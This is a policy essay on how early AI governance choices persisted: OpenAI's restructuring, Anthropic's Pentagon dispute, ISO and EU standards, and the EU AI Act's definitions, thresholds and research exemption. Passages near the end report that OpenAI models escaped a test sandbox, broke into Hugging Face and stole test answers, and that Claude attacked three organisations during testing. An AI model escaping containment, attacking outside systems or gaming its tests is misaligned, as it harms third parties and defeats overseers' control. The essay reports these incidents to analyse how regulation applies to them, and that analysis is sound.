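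A simplified example with invented figures shows what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all under a 100-fold cap. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the investors would take everything under the cap, while a 26 per cent stake would give the nonprofit $260 billion. If it paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the cap but only $1.3 trillion from the stake. The new arrangement is therefore better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily rich, the situation the cap was designed for. Dafoe had hoped in 2018 that companies might promise to share a windfall before anyone knew who would get it. The cap came close to such a promise, but OpenAI dropped it once an enormous windfall had become easier to imagine.

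### What is left of OpenAI's commitments

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside for another project (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). But OpenAI has kept the Charter online, and both states' documents refer to it. California's agreement requires the company to publish the Charter, while the Delaware Department of Justice says the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. California's list of changes that need the nonprofit's approval does not mention the Charter. It is therefore unclear whether anyone could make OpenAI assist a rival, and Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) called on the company to confirm that it is still committed to doing so.

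The safety committee has had more practical effect. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. As of September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier failures to contain the models. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

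Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring. One of the other two is the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) covered the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". Kolter's testimony is evidence against Weissman's claim, but OpenAI might have delayed the two models anyway.

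### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was not founded until 2021, but its dispute with the Pentagon concerned weapons and surveillance, the same two subjects as Google's pledge. The dispute shows what can happen when a government refuses to accept a company's limits.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used its model, Claude, or switch it off. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for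 AI's surveillance capabilities.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second implied that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon the next day, as Desmarais reports.

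The government relied on two laws about suppliers, passed in 2010 and 2018. Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that foreign adversaries would sabotage military computer systems. Officials used both laws against Anthropic, an American company, during a dispute over contract terms. This is an example of conversion, the use of an old rule for a new purpose. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

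In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, had not given it a fair chance to respond, and had applied the 2010 law beyond its definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor that was honest and open about its restrictions.

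On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the government has won under one of the two laws and lost under the other.

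Anthropic kept its limits, but they no longer restrain the military, which can buy from competitors. Hegseth told the company at the February meeting that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If Google had kept its 2018 ban and other developers had copied it, the Pentagon would have had fewer alternatives. This is speculative, and officials might have pressured all the developers instead. Still, such a limit is much stronger as an industry norm than as one company's policy.

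### Why some pledges lasted

The commitments differed in legal form and in who could enforce them.

| Commitment | Legal form | Who could enforce it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ban on AI for weapons, 2018 | Company web page | Google | Deleted in 2025 |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival, 2018 | Charter, later cited in agreements with two states | Unclear | Still published, but absent from OpenAI's 2026 principles |
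| Nonprofit control of OpenAI's business, 2019 | Corporate structure under charity law | Nonprofit board and two attorneys general | In force, but the mission has strict priority only on safety and security |
| Cap on OpenAI investors' returns, 2019 | Company operating agreement | Nonprofit board and two attorneys general | Removed in 2025 |
| Anthropic's two military limits | Contract terms | Anthropic, by refusing to sign or by suing | Kept, at the cost of its Pentagon contracts |

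Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to work for the benefit of humanity, as Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?*. Their pledges differ most clearly in whether somebody outside the company had both the legal power to enforce them and a reason to use it. OpenAI could not end the nonprofit's control without satisfying two attorneys general, while Google could delete its list without anyone's permission.

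OpenAI's profit cap was also written into a binding document, but that alone was not enough to preserve it. Delaware's review focused on the safety mission, the nonprofit's control and whether the nonprofit got a fair deal. A large shareholding could meet the last of these concerns. The cap would have protected the public mainly if OpenAI became immensely rich, and nobody with the power to block the restructuring insisted on keeping it.

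Staff can strengthen a pledge or defeat the people trying to enforce it. Google's employees won the weapons ban, and OpenAI's employees overturned their board's decision. They have leverage because their skills are scarce and rivals are willing to hire them, and they can use it for whatever they want at the time, which may include protecting the value of their shares. OpenAI had already signed its Pentagon deal when, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

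Investors pushed for Altman's return in 2023, but investors do not always oppose a company's limits. The Clearinghouse lists several socially minded investment groups among Anthropic's supporters in court. Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust can appoint most of the directors, as Stokel-Walker explains. This resembles OpenAI's arrangement, except that Anthropic is not a charity, so no attorney general has the same duty to protect its mission.

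Governments have both reinforced and undermined company commitments. State officials preserved much of OpenAI's structure, and legislators have since turned some voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. But federal officials punished Anthropic for a limit the government had accepted when it first bought Claude. A pledge that depends on a government's goodwill can fail when a different official takes charge.

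### Holding companies to their own words

A broken pledge may still matter if people use it to judge what the company did. The record since 2018 gives some support to this defence of early pledges.

Google's case offers weaker evidence. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the digital rights group EPIC, accused the company of breaking its promise, and Love and colleagues used screenshots of the old page to show what Google had removed. The 2018 text made the change easy to see and embarrassing to explain. But Google did not restore the ban, and embarrassment alone seems to have done the company little harm.

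The Charter had a more concrete effect. Critics quoted it in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* to argue that OpenAI had promised to put its charitable purpose above commercial goals. OpenAI (2025) also quoted it when defending its plans to California's attorney general. Both sides accepted a 2018 text as a standard for judging a 2025 restructuring, and the attorneys general then cited it in the final terms. A fixed text was especially useful because OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine years, eventually removing the word "safely", according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

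This is good evidence that an early document influenced a later one. OpenAI's failure to escape the nonprofit's control supports the stronger, middle reading of the claim, that early choices make some later ones harder. The company wanted a different structure, spent a year negotiating with two states, and had to accept continued oversight.

Most of the credit, however, belongs to the decision to found a nonprofit in 2015. That decision gave the attorneys general their authority, and they could probably have secured nonprofit control and the safety committee even without OpenAI's Charter. The founders could have started an ordinary company, but according to the open letter, they chose a nonprofit because they believed a commercial developer's profit motive would harm the public. If so, they foresaw the problem a decade early, though their solution was only partly effective once the company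 became valuable.

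## Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification for a product or process, such as the size of a shipping container or the steps a factory follows to control quality. A company cannot rewrite a standard alone the way it can delete its own pledge. Standards are usually voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) urged people concerned about advanced AI to join the committees that were just starting to write AI standards.

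### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Two Geneva organisations, ISO and IEC, publish many of the world's technical standards. Their members are national standards bodies. Experts in a working group write the first draft. Later drafts go to every member country, which collects opinions through a committee at home, as the Bureau of Indian Standards explains. Each country has one vote. Members aim for consensus, which doesn't require unanimity, and can often reach it through small changes to the text.

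Governments can then cite the published standard in regulations or require it from their suppliers. The US Department of Defense, for example, writes software engineering standards into some of its contracts. Large companies make similar demands, and a firm that follows a standard may pay less for insurance or find it easier to defend itself in court. The World Trade Organization (WTO) tells its members to base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. This covers existing rules too, so a new standard can expose an old national law to challenge. In practice the WTO rule is weak, because it has broad exceptions and governments have resolved few disputes under it.

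The EU has a more direct method. Since 1985, its product laws have set out only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards, according to the European Commission's reply to a complaint about AI standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, such as CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. If the Commission approves it, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to prove that its product breaks the law. A company that doesn't follow the standard can still comply with the law, but it must show this another way.

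### Cihon's argument

Cihon thought the international standards system could help govern the development of advanced AI. ISO and IEC already had experts, procedures and ways of getting standards into law, so "we do not necessarily need to design new institutions". By 2017, organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for the ISO and IEC information security standard. ISO's environmental management standard had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although getting one could cost over $100,000 per site. Cihon admitted that this standard had clearly not solved the world's environmental problems, and expected AI standards to succeed only partly.

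Standards could also help rivals trust each other. A lab that publicly commits to a standard reveals something about its practices without publishing dangerous research. States that agree on how to measure an AI system's abilities would have part of what they need for a treaty, much as the Vienna Convention came before limits on CFCs. If governments later created a specialised AI agency, it could adopt existing standards. The standards committees of 2019 might therefore influence the governance of far more capable systems.

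Cihon advised researchers to join early because standards committees tend to become more political over time. Mobile phone standards, for example, had gone through several generations by 2019, and the newest, 5G, had become a subject of dispute between the United States and China. AI standards were not yet as contentious, but few of the leading AI organisations, which Cihon most wanted to see involved, had joined. Only Google and Microsoft belonged to the US committee that fed into ISO and IEC's work on AI, and none belonged to the British one.

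Market forces would not make up for their absence. Wi-Fi equipment makers all gain by following the same specification, so nobody has to enforce it. A safety standard is more like a pollution limit, which each company would prefer its rivals to obey while it saves the money. Customers and regulators can change these incentives, but they have the least influence over work that is far from any sale. No customer asks a lab to certify an experiment on a new model, and the WTO rules don't cover basic research. Cihon therefore thought a safety standard for fundamental research was unlikely unless AI researchers deliberately worked to create one.

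The report sketched two standards that such an effort might produce. The first would begin as a checklist for researchers to complete before an experiment. Later versions would define levels of risk and set precautions for each, with outside certification. The second would give every country the same way to measure what AI systems can do.

### SC 42 and its management standard

Cihon recommended working with SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. The engineers' association IEEE was further along with its own AI standards, but there were fewer ways for those standards to become part of law. SC 42 was created in 2017, and in January 2019 it was drafting little more than basic definitions and reports on subjects such as bias. It had published six standards by December 2020, according to ISO, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* put the total at 45 in April 2026.

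The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes how an organisation should manage the AI it uses or develops. The organisation sets a policy, makes named people responsible, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects what goes wrong. It can then pay an outside auditor to certify that it does these things. ISO's older standards on quality and information security have the same structure. A certificate shows that a company has a procedure for assessing its AI risks, but not that any particular model is safe.

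*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) cites Anthropic and the IT company Infosys as early users of ISO/IEC 42001, but the 50 AI standards experts interviewed for the paper described such cases as exceptions. Adoption was rare partly because so many organisations were issuing similar documents that companies felt overwhelmed by the choice.

### European standards for the AI Act

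The EU's AI Act gives companies a much stronger reason to use standards. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI, the Act's term for systems, such as hiring software, that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The request covers ten areas, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

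The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, took legal effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert), about 18 months after the original deadline. The others were still in development, and the German standards body DIN (2026) was taking comments on the risk management draft until 11 November.

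According to the trade union confederation ETUC (2024), JTC 21 declined in 2024 to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the specificities of the European context. It did so although adopting more of what SC 42 had written could have saved work, and although the European Commission says it prefers to use international standards. The Commission also decided that 42001 did not fit the Act, because its goals and definitions differed from those of the quality management system the Act requires. It asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

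Much of the difference is about whose risk counts. ISO's general guidance defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company will often take this to mean its own objectives. A bank might then conclude that an unfair lending model poses little risk, because few customers will sue. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, the draft European standard covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the bank would have to consider the people it turns down. Companies that already use 42001 can keep much of their paperwork. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* points them to a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing system.

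It is hard to find out who writes these standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that a few large companies dominated the process, and asked the Commission which organisations the experts in JTC 21 worked for. The Commission replied that it had no documents showing this. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the complaint is right, the companies that can afford to take part are shaping the rules that regulators will use to judge them.

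### Fairness standards meet language models

Roberts and Ziosi used fairness in large language models to test whether standards can keep up with frontier AI. Committees had already published several documents on fairness, a relatively mature subject, but most of them assumed an AI system that sorts people or things into categories.

Under a US rule of thumb, it may indicate discrimination if a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Hiring software that accepts 50 of every 100 men should therefore accept at least 40 of every 100 women. But we can't use the rule to judge whether a chatbot that writes warmer references for men is fair, because the chatbot doesn't select anyone. One interviewee said that it would be illegal to deploy a standard based on the rule in the UK, which has different equality law.

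Standards bodies settle disagreements on technical grounds, which doesn't help much when people disagree about what is fair. One ISO and IEC report avoids the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy. The process is also slow. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, so a three-year project that began when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would have finished in March 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Efforts to include more people sometimes slowed the process further, because newcomers reopened questions that the committee had almost settled.

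Some of the labs that Cihon had found missing from standards bodies in 2019 were still missing. Interviewees said that certain big technology companies were very influential and placed experts on several national committees at once, but that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent. This may be because a language model works without a fairness standard, whereas early internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work at all. Cihon had predicted the labs' absence for much the same reason.

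Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should leave "leading-edge" problems to faster organisations and concentrate on "trailing-edge" ones, which experts already understand well. A standard might require developers to test a model before release and record the results. Specialists outside the standards body would write the tests and could revise them every few months.

This seems sensible, though one case can't settle the question for every frontier risk. People disagree about fairness far more than about whether AI should help someone make a biological weapon, so a committee might find it easier to agree on the aims of a standard for dangerous capabilities. But it would still be too slow to specify the tests, and might have to keep some of them secret.

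### Who writes guidance on frontier risks

SC 42 comes closest to the problem of losing control of AI in its work on human oversight. Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 42105* describes draft guidance on how people can monitor and control AI systems, but the guidance is general and meant for all types of organisations. In April 2026, the committee was also considering a standard on testing generative AI, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

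The European standards being developed cover high-risk systems. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. It preferred to try a code of practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. Independent experts prepared the code, which covers the most powerful models and gives their developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act.

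Newer organisations write much of the detailed guidance on frontier risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop and share safety practices, and companies can use its technical reports much like standards. Government safety institutes develop ways to test models. Both work faster than ISO and closer to the developers. The disadvantage is clearest for the Forum, whose members write guidance for themselves that no outsider can make them follow.

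The older organisations have tried to catch up. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has begun to produce "zero drafts", early texts open to wide comment before a formal committee takes over. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) expected the institutes to pass their expertise to existing standards bodies too, but Roberts and Ziosi found the links were still weak. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* invited people to work on a standard covering threats such as advanced cyberattacks and biological weapons. The work is going through INCITS, the US body that Cihon told researchers to join in 2019.

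| Document | Who writes it | Does it address frontier risks? | Legal effect in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 | Only through general risk management | None by itself |
| EN 18286 | JTC 21 | No, it is for high-risk systems | Presumption of conformity |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts | Yes | A way to show compliance, without the presumption |
| Frontier risk management standard | INCITS | Yes | None, since work has only begun |
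| Frontier Model Forum reports | Industry | Yes | None by themselves |

### What lasted and what had to be rewritten

Cihon was right that existing bodies would produce AI standards and that lawmakers would use some of them. Cihon's claim that no new institutions were needed holds up less well for frontier AI. But Cihon had hedged that claim, and had suggested that early work on safety procedures might go better outside ISO and IEC, with a formal committee adopting the results later. The new INCITS project may turn out to be an example of this approach.

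Cihon's proposed safety standard is also much like the frameworks that frontier developers began to publish in 2023, which match stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The proposal probably did not influence these frameworks. Cihon took the idea of risk levels from industrial safety standards, while Anthropic modelled its risk levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use.

Vocabulary is the best example of early content that survived. SC 42 was already drafting its standard on AI concepts and terms in January 2019. It published the standard in 2022 and is now adding terms for advanced AI, which is another case of layering. The more detailed work on risk and quality management was harder to carry over, because European officials wanted to protect different people from different harms than that work addressed. The problem with the fairness documents was that the technology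 had changed.

Management procedures have lasted much better, but they are older than AI governance. The EU's code of practice requires developers of the most powerful models to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces these roles to best practice in other safety-critical industries, so the code could have included them without SC 42's work.

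The EU's decision in 1985 to leave technical details to standards had a larger effect than anything an AI committee chose around 2019. Because of that decision, when JTC 21 was late, companies lacked the detail they needed to comply and legislators postponed the rules. The Commission is now trying to repair the system rather than replace it. It has proposed cutting the average time to write a standard from six years to four and using more outside specifications (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). This is good evidence for the middle reading of path dependence, but it concerns a choice made decades before the ones Cihon wanted to influence.

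It is harder to say what the absent labs could have achieved by joining in 2019. They would have been writing standards for systems like GPT-2, and later committees would probably have replaced any detailed tests. The experience might have been more useful than the tests, since one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Someone who started in mid-2019 would have been ready by JTC 21's first meeting, while someone who waited for the Commission's request in May 2023 would have had only a few months left before the first deadline.

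## Legal definitions and statutes

The Commission did not rely on ISO/IEC 42001, partly because the standard and the AI Act used different definitions. A law's definitions help determine who has to comply with it. They are also easier to trace than most early choices, because legislatures publish their drafts and unusual wording is easy to recognize when another country copies it.

### The OECD's definition of AI

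The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI on 22 May 2019. OECD (2019) describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The principles are not legally binding, and most are broad aims such as transparency and accountability. But the OECD attached a definition of an AI system that lawmakers could use.

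Under the OECD's 2019 definition, an AI system pursued "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The OECD revised the definition on 8 November 2023 to keep it technically accurate, including for generative AI. Under the new wording, which CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* gives in full, the objectives may be "explicit or implicit" and the outputs include content.

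Legislators have copied both versions. The table includes the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can also sign, and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI developers.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
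| Commission's proposal for the AI Act, 2021 | Human-defined | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
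| SB 53, 2025 | Explicit or implicit | Outputs in general |

The AI Act and the convention both use the OECD's phrase "adaptiveness after deployment", which their drafters are unlikely to have invented separately. Earlier EU drafts had departed from the OECD's definition. The Commission's proposal relied on a list of programming techniques. According to Pingen (2023), in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the member states narrowed the definition in December 2022 to machine learning and approaches based on logic or knowledge. The final Act went back to the OECD's wording, and its definition names no techniques.

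The OECD may also have borrowed from the Commission, which listed "content" as an output two years before the OECD did. But by late 2023, anyone updating a definition of AI would have thought of ChatGPT and added something similar.

In the United States, the 2019 wording remained in use after a change of policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI adopted the definition in the National AI Initiative Act, and so did the order President Trump replaced it with in January 2025.

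The definition has therefore lasted, but it makes little difference to frontier AI. A large language model meets both versions, and the duties that matter most to its developer depend on other terms. The phrase "human-defined objectives" was the most likely to cause trouble, because a company might have argued that the law did not cover an AI agent pursuing a goal nobody had given it. The OECD removed the phrase before most of the binding laws were finished. A shared definition still helps companies that sell in several countries, but this early choice has not constrained anyone much.

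### From ethics guidelines to a product law

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most regulators' efforts. The EU also began with guidelines. In April 2019 the Commission's expert group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed legal duties on all four for high-risk AI, and its proposal of April 2021 turned them into articles. The final Act cites the guidelines in its preamble, which shows that it drew on them. The Act left another of the seven requirements, the well-being of society and the environment, mostly to voluntary codes.

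The guidelines also had a short passage on longer-term concerns, which noted that many people considered ideas such as superintelligence unrealistic. The 2021 proposal had no duty corresponding to this passage.

The expert group supplied many of the law's aims, but the Commission modelled its structure on existing Commission rules for products such as machinery and toys. A provider first states what its AI system is for. If that purpose is on a list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, the provider has to manage the risks, check its data, keep records and allow for human oversight before selling the system. The provider must consider both the intended purpose and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. The provider of a system that recommends films has almost no duties.

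Assessing an AI system by its intended purpose works well for hiring software. It is much harder for a language model that can sort job applications and also look for flaws in an operating system, because the developer has no single purpose to assess. OpenAI had been offering access to GPT-3 since 2020, so the European Commission could have seen this difficulty when it published its proposal for the AI Act.

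### Duties for general-purpose models

The member states' first response was to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a draft from 29 November, selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. A company that gave the system a specific purpose, for example by building it into hiring software, would be responsible instead. The draft's preamble listed examples including speech recognition and translation, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces. The drafters seem to have been thinking of components rather than anything like a modern AI agent.

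Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) welcomed this exclusion in *Proposed EU AI Act* because they found it hard to see how anyone could assess a system's risks without knowing its use. But they also pointed out that many AI systems are derived from a few general-purpose ones, so the general-purpose systems might be the best place to regulate.

A year later, on 6 December 2022, the Council of the EU (2022), which represents the member states, announced that certain requirements for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose AI used in those systems, but only after the Commission had worked out how. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to affect the text.

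In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed direct duties for the developers of the underlying models. In November France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation, and for some weeks it was uncertain whether the duties would survive. Negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. The 2021 structure did not prevent these rules, but it influenced their form. Negotiators kept the rules on uses and added a separate set for models, which is a clear case of layering.

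Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose AI model now has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including harm from cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

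Legislators needed a way to identify these models. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a model belongs in the group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A rule of thumb for a standard language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of words in its training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or about a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ and is well above it.

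Training computation is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency doubled every year, a developer could match a model just over the threshold three years later with an eighth of the computation, well below the threshold. The threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses after training, when it works on a problem for a user.

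The Act allows for this drift by letting the Commission change the number or add other indicators without a new law. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. As with the limits on CFCs, officials can therefore correct an outdated number more easily than an outdated category.

### The research exemption

Product law usually starts to apply when someone sells a product or puts it into use. An advanced AI model can be dangerous earlier, because its developer may run it for months before release. For example, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was available within OpenAI for six months before the public could use it.

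The Commission's 2021 proposal left it unclear whether the Act covered research. In the same November draft that excluded general-purpose AI, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added an exemption for systems used solely for research and development. Kazim and colleagues had asked for such a change because the ambiguity might have burdened universities and small companies, but they warned that companies could present commercial work as research.

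The research exemption in the European Union's AI Act grew during drafting. The preamble to the 2021 draft referred to research on AI "systems", while Recital 25 of the final Act refers to "systems and models" and also mentions testing. Article 2(6) of the final Act excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

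Nobody had much reason to examine the second exclusion closely until the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web reported that two OpenAI models had reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software, then stolen the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

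The companies' best legal argument is that they were testing models, and Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. This argument would fail if the models were already on the market when they were tested. The exception for testing in real-world conditions may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its agents to attack anyone.

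The Commission has at least two possible replies. The first relies on the duties for advanced models, which require developers to reduce serious risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The code of practice applies these duties throughout a model's life. On this view, a company that sells a finished model should have considered during development whether the model might escape. But the Commission would still have to explain why Article 2(8) does not exclude the same activity.

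The second reply, from Pistillo of Apollo Research, is that a developer may put an AI system "into service" by using it for its own work. If so, the developer cannot rely on Article 2(8) after that point, and the exclusion for scientific research may not apply to work aimed at better products. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, which gives special treatment to scientific research that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, but treats efforts to scale up production as product development.

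That reading could bring a lot of internal AI use under the Act, but it has weaknesses in this case. Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use arguably falls outside the Act. The definition of putting a system into service also refers to use "in the Union", and both companies are American.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) brought the dispute to wider attention in October. The Commission had decided that the documents both companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, and had asked them how they contain, evaluate and monitor their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers believe the research exemption puts testing outside the scope of the rules.

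The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, and a Commission spokesperson said officials were still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the plans thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales.

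The duties for advanced models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. OpenAI disclosed its incident a few days before the Commission gained these powers.

If the exemption does block the Commission, early wording will have limited the oversight of frontier AI, though this would only partly match what the researchers of 2018 to 2020 had in mind. The exemption dates from late 2021, and legislators widened it in negotiations that continued after GPT-4 came out. They were free to change the earlier text, though it probably made an exemption the natural starting point.

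Legislators also had an alternative in the Council of Europe's convention, which the Commission helped to negotiate. It excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A similar exception for testing that could harm outsiders would have made the Commission's position much stronger. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this looks closer to third-degree path dependence than most cases in AI governance, because a better wording was available at the time. It is less certain that legislators had good reason to expect agents to escape. Researchers had warned about loss of control for years, but nobody had yet reported a case like this one.

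Some of the people who made the original argument are now advising on the outcome. According to the European Commission, Stix is a member of its scientific panel on AI, whose members have nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

### How company frameworks became law

Safety frameworks entered legislation more directly. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks over the next eight months. Each framework matches safeguards to dangerous abilities and explains how the company will test for those abilities. The British government had asked developers for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish them.

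The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most advanced models to write a "Safety and Security Framework". California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. New York's RAISE Act requires something similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

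| | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 | RAISE Act as agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
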